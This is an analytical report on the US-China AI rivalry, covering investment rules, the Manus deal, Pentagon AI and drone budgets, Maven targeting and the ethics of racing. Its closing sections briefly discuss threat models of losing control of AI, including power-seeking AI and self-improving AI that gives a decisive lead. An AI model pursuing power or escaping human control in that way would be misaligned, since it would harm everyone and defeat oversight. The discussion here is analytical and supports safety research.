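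Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how often companies mention China when they explain their AI spending. Existing counts track other words. Molla counted 39 mentions of "AI" by Amazon's Andy Jassy on one earnings call, and Estrada (2025) reported that more companies were mentioning AI on their calls while mentions of uncertainty declined.

Even a count of how often companies mention China would be hard to interpret, because they also discuss it as a market, a source of parts and a target of tariffs. A better study would compare companies that face Chinese competition with similar ones that don't, and test whether the first group increased its spending more after a strong Chinese AI release.

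The scale of American spending also suggests that competition with China isn't its main cause. American companies spend about six times as much as Chinese ones on AI infrastructure, far more than they would need to stay ahead. Their reaction to Chinese spending, the k in Richardson's equations, is therefore probably small.

China may have more influence over when American companies release their models than over their investment. Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used leaderboard when it appeared, and a few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which ranked first. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories hold back finished models until a competitor forces them to act, though Taboga found no public evidence of this. Anthropic couldn't have trained Claude Opus 5 in those few days, so it must have invested in the model before Kimi K3 appeared.

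The rivalry could also keep spending high even if it doesn't make spending grow. If American companies ever wanted to slow down together, a Chinese industry only a few months behind would give them a reason not to. This effect wouldn't appear in budgets during a boom, when nobody wants to slow down.

### American money in Chinese AI

The rivalry has had a clearer effect on American investment in China. But American venture investment there began falling before Washington restricted it, so the restrictions themselves can't explain the initial drop. PitchBook, which tracks private deals, counted $32.9 billion of venture investment in China by US-based firms in 2021 and $9.7 billion in 2022. Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies, pandemic lockdowns and a slowing economy had all made China less attractive. Expectations of American restrictions may also have contributed.

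President Biden ordered the first limits on American investment in Chinese chips and AI in August 2023, and they took effect in January 2025. Americans had to notify the Treasury of some investments and were barred from making others. For AI, the rules depended on a system's purpose and the computing power used to train it. The Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, according to the US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That is about five a month, whereas American investors once made hundreds of Chinese deals a year.

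The same document proposes much stricter rules. In December 2025, Congress ordered an expansion of the rules, and the Treasury published its draft on 22 October 2026. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains that the draft would ban Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. It drops the computing thresholds because the Treasury no longer thinks a single benchmark can identify advanced models. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* notes that the definition of AI would also cover robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The public can comment until 7 December, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027.

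The draft rule excludes many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*. Americans would therefore probably still be able to buy shares in a listed laboratory such as Zhipu, but not to join a private funding round for Moonshot. Wiseman and Tang also write that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. But Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) says that this threshold affects only the duty to notify, and that the bans would apply to investments of any size.

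The stock-market exception makes more sense if the Treasury is worried about expertise as well as money. Biden warned in his order of "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment and help companies succeed. A venture capitalist might introduce a start-up to customers, help it hire, or advise its founders, while someone who buys a few shares on an exchange does none of this.

On its own, cutting off American money would probably achieve little, since China's younger laboratories raised far more in 2026 than in 2025, after most American venture capital had left. European investors could also still invest. Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules, partly because American companies will complain about competitors that don't face them.

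### Manus

The start-up Manus shows how both governments can block the same company. Manus makes an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports without step-by-step instructions. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025 the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, and the US Treasury began to look into the deal.

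Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move as a way to avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI. The Treasury then struggled to justify its review because the company was now based in Singapore.

Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion, and Chinese regulators soon opened an investigation. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). In spring 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission cited national security and ordered Meta to undo the purchase. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts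 Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*).

On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since Meta's takeover (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). Even the Chinese state newspaper China Daily called the separation a rare unwinding of a major cross-border technology deal (*Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026).

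The sum was small for Meta, at about 1.5% of its planned capital spending for 2026. The order matters more to founders and venture capitalists, because it shows that Beijing may still claim a say over a company that has left China. The proposed American rules could also affect such companies. They would cover any company that does most of its business in China, wherever it has its headquarters, and any company whose management a Chinese citizen can direct. A start-up like Manus could then lose access to American investors because of its Chinese founders, and be unable to sell itself to an American company because Beijing objects.

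## How the rivalry affects defence and government spending in the West

The rivalry with China is easier to see in public budgets than in company accounts, because officials must justify their spending requests. American officials often cite China in strategy papers and in calls for new programmes. They cite it less for the largest sums, which the Pentagon wants for drones and data centres. Congress has so far approved little of that money.

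Public spending on AI is small compared with private spending. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) puts direct federal contracts for AI at over $7 billion in 2026. That is about 1% of the capital spending of the six largest American hyperscalers.

### Programmes that cite the race

Claims about China don't always lead to spending. The top recommendation in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). The commission didn't say how much the programme should cost or how to invest the money, and Congress has not created it.

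The Genesis Mission came closer. Trump's order also compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, and described "a race for global technology dominance" without naming a rival. But the programme uses the Department of Energy's laboratories and supercomputers for science, not to build AGI. The order provided no money. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for the mission, which is less than the big hyperscalers spend in a day.

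The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel involved far more money. In August 2025 Washington agreed to take just under 10% of the company in return for $8.9 billion in subsidies it had already committed. Intel was due to receive $5.7 billion of this in grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, and the other $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the deal to American "dominance in artificial intelligence" and to national security.

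Intel sells few AI chips, but it is the main American-owned company trying to make the most advanced processors in the United States. A government stake in Intel is insurance against losing access to Taiwan's factories, much as China's chip spending is insurance against American export controls.

The Pentagon wants to invest in more companies. Its 2027 budget request includes $20 billion to support loans by its Office of Strategic Capital, which can lend up to $200 billion. It also requests $1 billion for a new investment fund that could invest in areas such as AI hardware. Like China's government guidance funds, the loans and the fund are supposed to draw private investors into industries that the state considers important.

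### The Pentagon's 2027 request

For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) reports that this was the first time the two had their own budget line, and that $9.4 billion of it was for aerial drones. In justifying the overall budget, the Department of Defense's *FY2026 Budget Request Overview Book* lists "China's unprecedented military buildup" among the main dangers, after the vulnerability of the American homeland.

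The request for 2027, published in April 2026, was on another scale. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, asked for $1.1 trillion in ordinary funding and another $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in each house of Congress pass a spending bill. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) sets aside $102.5 billion of the extra money for AI and autonomous systems:

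- **Drones:** $53.6 billion, which the department justifies by "lessons learned from recent conflicts".
- **"Sovereign" AI infrastructure:** $46 billion for data centres and smaller computing units, most of which the government would own. The department's main complaint is about waste, because its offices now buy separate clusters of chips as they need them.
- **"AI-enabled deterrence":** $2.4 billion for work whose details are secret.
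- **"Pace-setting" projects:** $500 million to speed up the use of AI in areas such as intelligence reports and maintenance, so that the military can "stay ahead of our adversaries".

China is surely one of those adversaries, but it does not appear by name in any of these public explanations. In its case for the drone money, quoted by MeriTalk, the administration refers to cheap drones in the hands of "near-peer competitors, rogue states, and non-state actors". China fits only the first description. The secret parts of the request may contain more about China.

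Much of the drone money would not go to AI. It includes $16.9 billion for buying drones and similar craft, $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones, $13.5 billion for supply sites and containers, and $4.3 billion for training and staff. Only $4.5 billion is for the software and controls that let autonomous machines work together. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) also includes $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, which brings the total for drones and defences against them to over $74 billion.

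### From the Pacific to Iran

In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to counter China by fielding thousands of cheap drones (Defense One, 2026). Progress was slow and funding was uncertain. In late 2025 the Pentagon folded the programme into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which had $225.9 million for 2026.

The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for DAWG for 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The United States was at war with Iran when the Pentagon made the request. The headline of Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) links the request to weapons used in that war, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) told Congress that its own budget addressed shortfalls revealed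 by Epic Fury, the American operation against Iran.

However, the Iran war can't explain the size of the whole budget, because Trump called for $1.5 trillion on 7 January 2026, seven weeks before the fighting began, citing "these very troubled and dangerous times". The war more plausibly affected which weapons the Pentagon prioritised.

China's influence is clearest outside the AI budget, in the Pentagon's request for $48.7 billion for critical minerals, including rare earths and materials for microelectronics. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* argues that China's recent export restrictions exposed the danger of relying on "a single adversarial nation" for processed materials. In this security dilemma, Washington restricted chips, Beijing then restricted minerals, and the Pentagon asked for money to find other suppliers.

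The Pentagon also publishes a total for deterring conflict in the Pacific: $11.7 billion for 2027, or under 1% of the full request. This greatly understates what America spends with China in mind, because it leaves out anything the military could easily move to another region. That would exclude most drones and nearly all software.

### What Congress has agreed to

Most of the new AI money depended on a reconciliation bill that Congress has not passed. By August, three of the four congressional defence committees had approved versions of the ordinary budget, but none had taken up the extra $350 billion, according to Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026). Republicans were instead working on a bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions used against Iran.

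In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He added that any smaller bill would have to cover what Venezuela and Iran had cost the Pentagon, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, which makes a large Republican spending bill even less likely.

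Senate appropriators have proposed keeping a small part of the drone money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a draft bill that includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, of which an extra $3 billion is for DAWG. If DAWG also received the $1 billion in the Pentagon's ordinary budget, it would have $4 billion, about 7% of what the Pentagon wanted but nearly 18 times the group's 2026 budget.

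In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the senators give "increasingly aligned adversaries" as their reason, naming Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. They also object to paying for lasting needs with one-off sums. Congress passed a first reconciliation bill for defence in July 2025, and almost a year later the Pentagon had committed only half of the money to contracts and other uses.

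| Programme | Main public reason | Amount sought or announced | Committed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme | Racing to AGI | No figure | Nothing |
| Genesis Mission | "A race for global technology dominance" | $320 million in December 2025 | Up to that amount, as first announced |
| Stake in Intel | AI dominance and national security | $8.9 billion | $8.9 billion, from existing chip programmes |
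| Critical minerals | Dependence on China and other foreign suppliers | $48.7 billion | No reconciliation money |
| DAWG drones | Lessons of recent wars | $54.6 billion | $225.9 million for 2026; about $4 billion for 2027 in a Senate draft |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | Wasteful buying of computing power | $46 billion | No reconciliation money |

The sovereign AI programme has the least secure funding of these. It received none in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*, and the Pentagon requested all of its 2027 funding through reconciliation. The $100 billion American military push into AI and autonomy reported in headlines is therefore still a proposal.

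Congress may still give autonomous weapons a more permanent place in the military. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill would create a combatant command for autonomous systems. The command would have senior officers to argue for its budget every year, regardless of which adversary the US was preparing to fight.

### What Maven does

The Maven targeting system is an example of what military AI spending can buy, and much of the demand for it comes from wars against opponents other than China. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017. He had argued that the United States needed AI to keep an advantage over China and Russia, but the project's first job was to identify objects in drone video for the campaign against Islamic State.

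The current version of Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. Newsweek reported in November that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a court filing that a government version of xAI's Grok had supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours as part of Maven. The system also reportedly ran Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the model's military use.

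An American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

Maven costs little compared with the rest of the 2027 request. ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* reports that the Pentagon wants that sum over five years for Maven and a related network that passes targets to weapons, up from nearly $1.3 billion in the previous plan. That averages $460 million a year, less than 1% of the 2027 request for DAWG. A system can therefore change how an army fights without a large rise in spending, so budgets are an unreliable guide to how far military AI has spread.

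A war with Iran can also intensify the rivalry with China. Kempkey and colleagues see smaller wars as testing grounds for military AI, and describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already exchanging military knowledge. Chinese officers who saw how fast Maven worked in Iran would have reason to want something similar, even though the United States had not used it against China.

### What is known about Chinese military AI

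Chinese strategists expect AI to change war as much as computer networks did. They call the result "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps commanders understand a battle and decide faster, and machines do more of the fighting. In its 2019 defence white paper, China said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" through new technology.

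Some of this thinking came directly from watching the United States. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the analyst Elsa Kania found that Chinese military thinkers had closely studied American plans for AI and autonomous weapons. They were also struck when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat a human champion at the board game Go. These findings are better evidence that China was reacting to the United States than anything in the budgets, but they concern ideas, and an army can adopt a rival's ideas without matching its spending.

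China publishes no total for military AI spending, so researchers estimate it from contracts. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found 343 contracts for AI equipment in purchasing records from 2020. It estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on such equipment. The purchases included software for analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need repair, and helping autonomous vehicles navigate and recognise targets.

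A later study from the same centre, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Many suppliers were fairly young companies that reported no state ownership, working alongside the traditional state arms makers. The Chinese military, like the American one, is buying AI from the civilian technology industry.

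The two studies used different samples and covered periods of different lengths, so the larger number of notices doesn't mean that Chinese purchases grew eightfold. Public notices also leave out secret purchases and work inside military laboratories, which probably include the most important projects. A contract shows that an office wanted a system, but not that it got one that works in combat.

### Whether the two sides are reacting to each other

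Total military spending in China and the US isn't clearly growing by more than 10% a year, the threshold in Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race. China's official defence budget rose 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, though outside estimates put its actual spending higher. The US budget that congressional committees have approved would be about 9% above the 2026 total, which included money from the first reconciliation bill. The full request would have raised it by 42%. Senate appropriators say their record bill amounts to only 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

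The Pentagon's funding requests for military AI are growing much faster. Its requests for AI, drones and other autonomous systems rose from $13.4 billion for 2026 to about $123 billion for 2027, though the two totals may not count the same things. If the appropriators get their way, actual spending will grow far more slowly, though DAWG's will still grow fast. There is no comparable series for China, so nobody outside its government can say whether its spending on military AI is growing abnormally fast.

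Smith's objection to Richardson, that two countries may both be reacting to somebody else, fits the growth in American drone spending well. The war in Ukraine showed how useful cheap drones could be, and Iran's drones forced the United States to use expensive interceptors. China could have drawn the same lessons and bought similar weapons without reacting to American spending.

China explains only part of the proposed increase in DAWG's budget. It was the reason for Replicator, whose work DAWG took over, and American planners would want autonomous weapons for a war over Taiwan. But the Pentagon gave DAWG only $225.9 million for 2026, when China's build-up was already its leading foreign concern. It asked for 240 times as much once the United States was fighting Iran and Trump had called for a far larger total budget.

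On this evidence, military AI is growing fast in the US and at an unknown rate in China, and the two countries' reactions to each other are easier to see in doctrine than in spending.

### Whether public money brings in private research

Supporters of government spending on AI often compare the present to 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. Within a year, the United States had responded by creating NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. Federal research spending rose to nearly 2% of GDP by 1964, and NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget in 1966.

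Many American leaders also overestimated the Soviet Union, believing in a "missile gap" in its favour that turned out not to exist. The money still produced useful research, but a large budget doesn't prove that the fear behind it was justified.

In *Moonshot* (2025), Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley measured the economic effects of the space race. They used Soviet strengths in space technology to predict which American industries and places would receive extra research money for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. They found that NASA's spending raised output and employment in space-related manufacturing, but only by about as much as ordinary government spending does, not by the exceptional amount that the Moon programme's admirers often claim.

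Defence research more broadly seems to attract private money. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), using data on 26 industries in OECD countries and on individual French companies. A government may back an industry because it is already booming or because it is in trouble, so simply comparing industries that receive a lot of public money with those that receive little would be misleading.

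They got round this problem in three steps:

1. They took changes in each country's total defence research budget, which depend largely on wars and politics.
2. They divided each change among industries according to the shares that those industries usually received. When defence research rises, for example, aerospace gains more than food processing, however good its commercial prospects are.
3. They tested whether companies' own research spending rose after these predicted increases.

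A 10% increase in government-funded research led to about 5 or 6% more privately funded research in the same industry or company. Research employment also rose, so the extra money didn't just raise scientists' pay. Companies in the same industry abroad did more research too, which means one country's defence budget can help its rivals' industries.

This is strong evidence that public research money does not simply replace private money, but it applies to only part of the 2027 request. The Pentagon classified the DAWG money as research and development, although much of it would go on drones, supply sites and training. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, told reporters that "you can buy items with research and development" funds, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

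The estimate also comes from ordinary budget changes, not from a programme that grows 240-fold in a year. Companies can't hire experienced researchers or buy advanced chips that fast. If the Pentagon spent $46 billion on data centres during a chip shortage, it might take chips from American laboratories or raise chip prices, at least until factories expanded. As the Senate appropriators themselves argue, one-off money would be less likely to encourage private research, because a company needs to expect steady orders before it builds a laboratory or a production line.

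### Europe between two suppliers

European governments also talk about an AI race, but their position differs from Washington's because they depend on American companies for cloud computing and the best models, and on China for many raw materials and electronic goods.

The EU's plans for AI computing are growing. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. When EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November 2026, she spoke of seven gigafactories costing about €30 billion and said Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty, Xinhua reported. The €30 billion plan relies on private as well as public investors, and no government has committed the €500 billion.

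The largest American hyperscalers spend €30 billion in a little over two weeks. €500 billion spread over several years would be less than they are spending in 2026 alone. At the end of November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI warned that Europe risked falling further behind unless it acted immediately. The envoy proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 and concentrating on health, manufacturing, robotics and other sectors, according to EUbusiness. The proposal is closer to China's official emphasis on using AI than to a race for the most capable model.

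European leaders say they fear both the United States and China. When von der Leyen announced the first gigafactories, she rejected the idea that the two countries had already won, saying that "the AI race is far from being over". "Falling behind" can refer to either country, but "sovereignty" is mainly about dependence, and Europe depends much more on the United States for AI.

Events in 2026 gave Europeans reason to worry about relying on foreign AI. In June the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, as Al Majalla reports, and the Trump administration has increasingly tied access to American AI to talks on trade and security. In July Chinese officials were reportedly considering limiting foreigners' access to some advanced Chinese AI. A European company that relied on either country's models could lose access for reasons unrelated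 to Europe.

New computing centres, known as gigafactories, would give European developers an alternative to American clouds, but the best chips for these centres still come from Nvidia, an American company. Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, argues that countries in this position can choose their dependencies carefully without siding with either the United States or China. Most of these countries accept that they will rely on one or both for some time. Building some capacity of their own would mainly give them more bargaining power.

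Europe's defence budgets are rising too, though Chinese AI has little to do with it. NATO members agreed in The Hague in 2025 to raise defence spending to 5% of GDP, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and under pressure from Trump to rely less on American forces.

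## Geopolitical motives against ethical considerations

According to the race argument, a country must not slow or restrict AI because its rival will not. American officials and executives have used it to defend looser regulation, larger military contracts and faster construction of data centres. It depends on four claims:

1. China will go on developing advanced AI whatever the West does.
2. The country that leads will gain lasting power.
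3. A Chinese lead would be morally worse than an American one.
4. Restraint would cost the United States its lead.

The geopolitical argument for racing China on AI is also an ethical one, because it rests on the claim that a Chinese lead would be morally worse. Some people want to race so that a dictatorship can't dominate the world, while others want to slow down so that AI doesn't escape human control. Both groups have moral reasons, but they disagree about which danger is greater.

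### How well the four claims hold up

China will certainly keep developing AI. Its leaders chose that course in 2017, largely for economic reasons that American restraint wouldn't remove. But the race argument is often about superintelligence, and the Chinese state isn't visibly racing to build that. If the United States paused, Beijing might relax or see an opening, and nobody knows which. Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in such a race either. Rendall and colleagues point to its approval of H200 sales to China, which put commerce ahead of security.

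Amadori and colleagues set out the reasoning behind the belief that the leader in AI gains lasting power. In this account, AI systems take over AI research, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader uses its better AI to develop new weapons, such as huge drone swarms or defences that can stop nuclear missiles. It can then disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. The argument assumes that the leader can control its own AI.

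So far there is little sign of a lead that keeps growing. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". But the lag of the best Chinese open models at release shrank from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to about two months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The prediction could still come true, because AI has only recently begun to do much of the research. Even if it does, the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents from a superintelligence.

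A Chinese lead would probably be worse for political freedom, since China has no competitive elections or independent courts. But Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators at home. An AI that nobody controlled would be equally dangerous whichever country built it.

The case for racing also depends on how much worse a Chinese lead would be than an American one. Suppose the risk of losing control of AI is 10% under restraint and 20% under racing. If control is kept, the US has a 50% chance of leading under restraint and an 80% chance under racing. If an American lead is valued at 1 and a loss of control at 0, racing is the better choice only if a Chinese lead is valued at less than about 0.66. If racing raises the risk to only 12%, that threshold rises to about 0.93. Two people who both value a Chinese lead at 0.8 could therefore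 disagree about racing because they disagree about the risk.

The United States could adopt some kinds of restraint without losing its lead. If every new American model had to spend 30 days in safety tests before release, its developer could train the next one in the meantime, so the delays wouldn't build up. On current lags, most American models would still come out before their Chinese equivalents. A unilateral six-month halt to all training, however, would use up the entire published lead. The race argument is therefore much stronger against a unilateral pause than against most of the laws that companies use it to oppose.

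### The case for a democratic lead

The best arguments for a democratic lead treat it as a way to make AI safer. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" of democracies, an idea he credited to a RAND draft. According to Transformer, the allies would develop AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to chips. Backed by military superiority, they would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for becoming more democratic. Amodei hoped the result could be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War.

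Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case the same year in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that if AI began to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months could separate a roughly human-level system from a vastly superhuman one. A country could spend some of that time on safety only if it had a comfortable lead. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer China a deal that included safety rules, a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

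The point about spare time is a good one and agrees with the safety-race models, in which a leader with a larger lead takes fewer risks. But the leader has to use the lead for safety. A three-month lead allows at most three months of extra care, and neither essay's plan works if the government in charge would rather use the time to get further ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would choose caution, because it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They also think Aschenbrenner assumes too easily that China would wait to be beaten instead of attacking first.

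Both men have a financial interest in the policies they recommend. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Amodei's company, Anthropic, benefits from chip controls because they hold back its Chinese competitors. But *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is Anthropic's own, but giving up revenue for a policy is better evidence of conviction than writing an essay about it.

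### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: China might overtake it, the two countries might go to war, or humanity might lose control of AI.

The danger of being overtaken is the least persuasive of these arguments against racing. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States, whether the United States races or goes slowly. The argument works only if American racing would make China try much harder than it does now. Rendall and colleagues think it might, but nobody can yet show that they are right.

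The account of how war might start is more convincing. Governments can count missiles but not AI capability, so both sides could think they were stronger and expect to win. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that the other's hackers were already inside its systems. A weaker nuclear power might automate launch decisions to keep up. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, designed to retaliate if its leaders were dead, is a precedent.

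They are more doubtful that either country would deliberately attack to stop the other's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if it saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

The danger of losing control arises because it is quicker to build a powerful AI without making it safe. A race would leave less time for safety research, draw money and researchers away from it, and encourage secrecy. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought they would otherwise lose to a rival. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A power-seeking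 AI would not necessarily succeed in taking over, so the survey doesn't show that 40% expected a catastrophe.

The three authors want the United States to do more AI safety research and share the results even with China, because no country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. They don't ask it to stop developing AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues from American self-interest that the United States should show restraint, because a rival that felt cornered might start a preventive war, which would severely harm Americans too.

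### Deregulation in the name of competition

American politicians and companies have used a foreign policy concern to argue against domestic rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any safety rule could. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and also warned about authoritarian regimes that use AI for surveillance and propaganda. A month later, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

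Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, identifies three assumptions behind this belief and rejects all three. One is that speed produces a durable lead. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so Abiri concludes that countries are giving up lasting safety for a brief advantage. However, benchmark gaps can understate the real difference between models. If leads do disappear within months, the United States also has less reason to fear a Chinese lead.

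Another assumption is that regulation slows companies down a lot. Abiri cites research on environmental rules, including a review that found their effects on competitiveness were generally small. This is useful evidence that companies exaggerate the burden of regulation, but it may apply less to AI, because car and chemical makers were not trying to stay three months ahead of a rival.

Abiri argues that gaining speed by dropping safeguards makes a country less safe overall, because it leaves false information and cyberattacks unchecked in the near term, makes biological weapons easier to build later, and weakens human control over AGI in the long run. These harms cross borders, so a country that drops its own safeguards endangers itself as well as its rivals. This point is the best part of Abiri's argument, and it holds even if regulation does slow companies down.

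The clearest test of the geopolitical argument in Congress was a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters said the United States would lose the AI race to China without it, and the House of Representatives passed it in May 2025 as part of a larger bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, after objections from many Republican governors and others who wanted to keep state protections for children and consumers. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing a race with adversaries.

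California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Opponents warned on a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but his main stated objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These requirements would do little to reduce a US lead over China.

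### Technology firms as power brokers

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology firms and investors have used the idea of a race with China to get the policies they want. Samm Sacks of New America described the technique to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

The pattern goes back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could put American companies behind Chinese ones. Later examples, which Transformer collects in an article about the paper, include:

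- **OpenAI:** Its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and connect it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.
- **Scale AI:** Alexandr Wang, then its chief executive, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.
- **Meta:** It funded the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements about the race and warned that state AI laws would help China "surge ahead".
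- **Leading the Future:** OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched this political fund in 2025. It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that it says would help China.

Copyright is the clearest case in which commercial motives explain more than geopolitical ones. Looser copyright rules might help American laboratories compete with Chinese ones, but they would certainly save the American laboratories money and protect them from lawsuits, so OpenAI would have wanted such rules even if China had no AI industry.

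The argument that the US must win the AI race has supported opposite policies. Under Biden, officials who thought AGI might arrive soon wanted to keep chips away from China, and Anthropic agreed. Under Trump, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, which suited Nvidia. Since both chip controls and chip sales can count as ways to win, a government can't choose between them on the race argument alone. Companies with access to officials help to shape that choice, and each recommends the policy that suits its business or beliefs.

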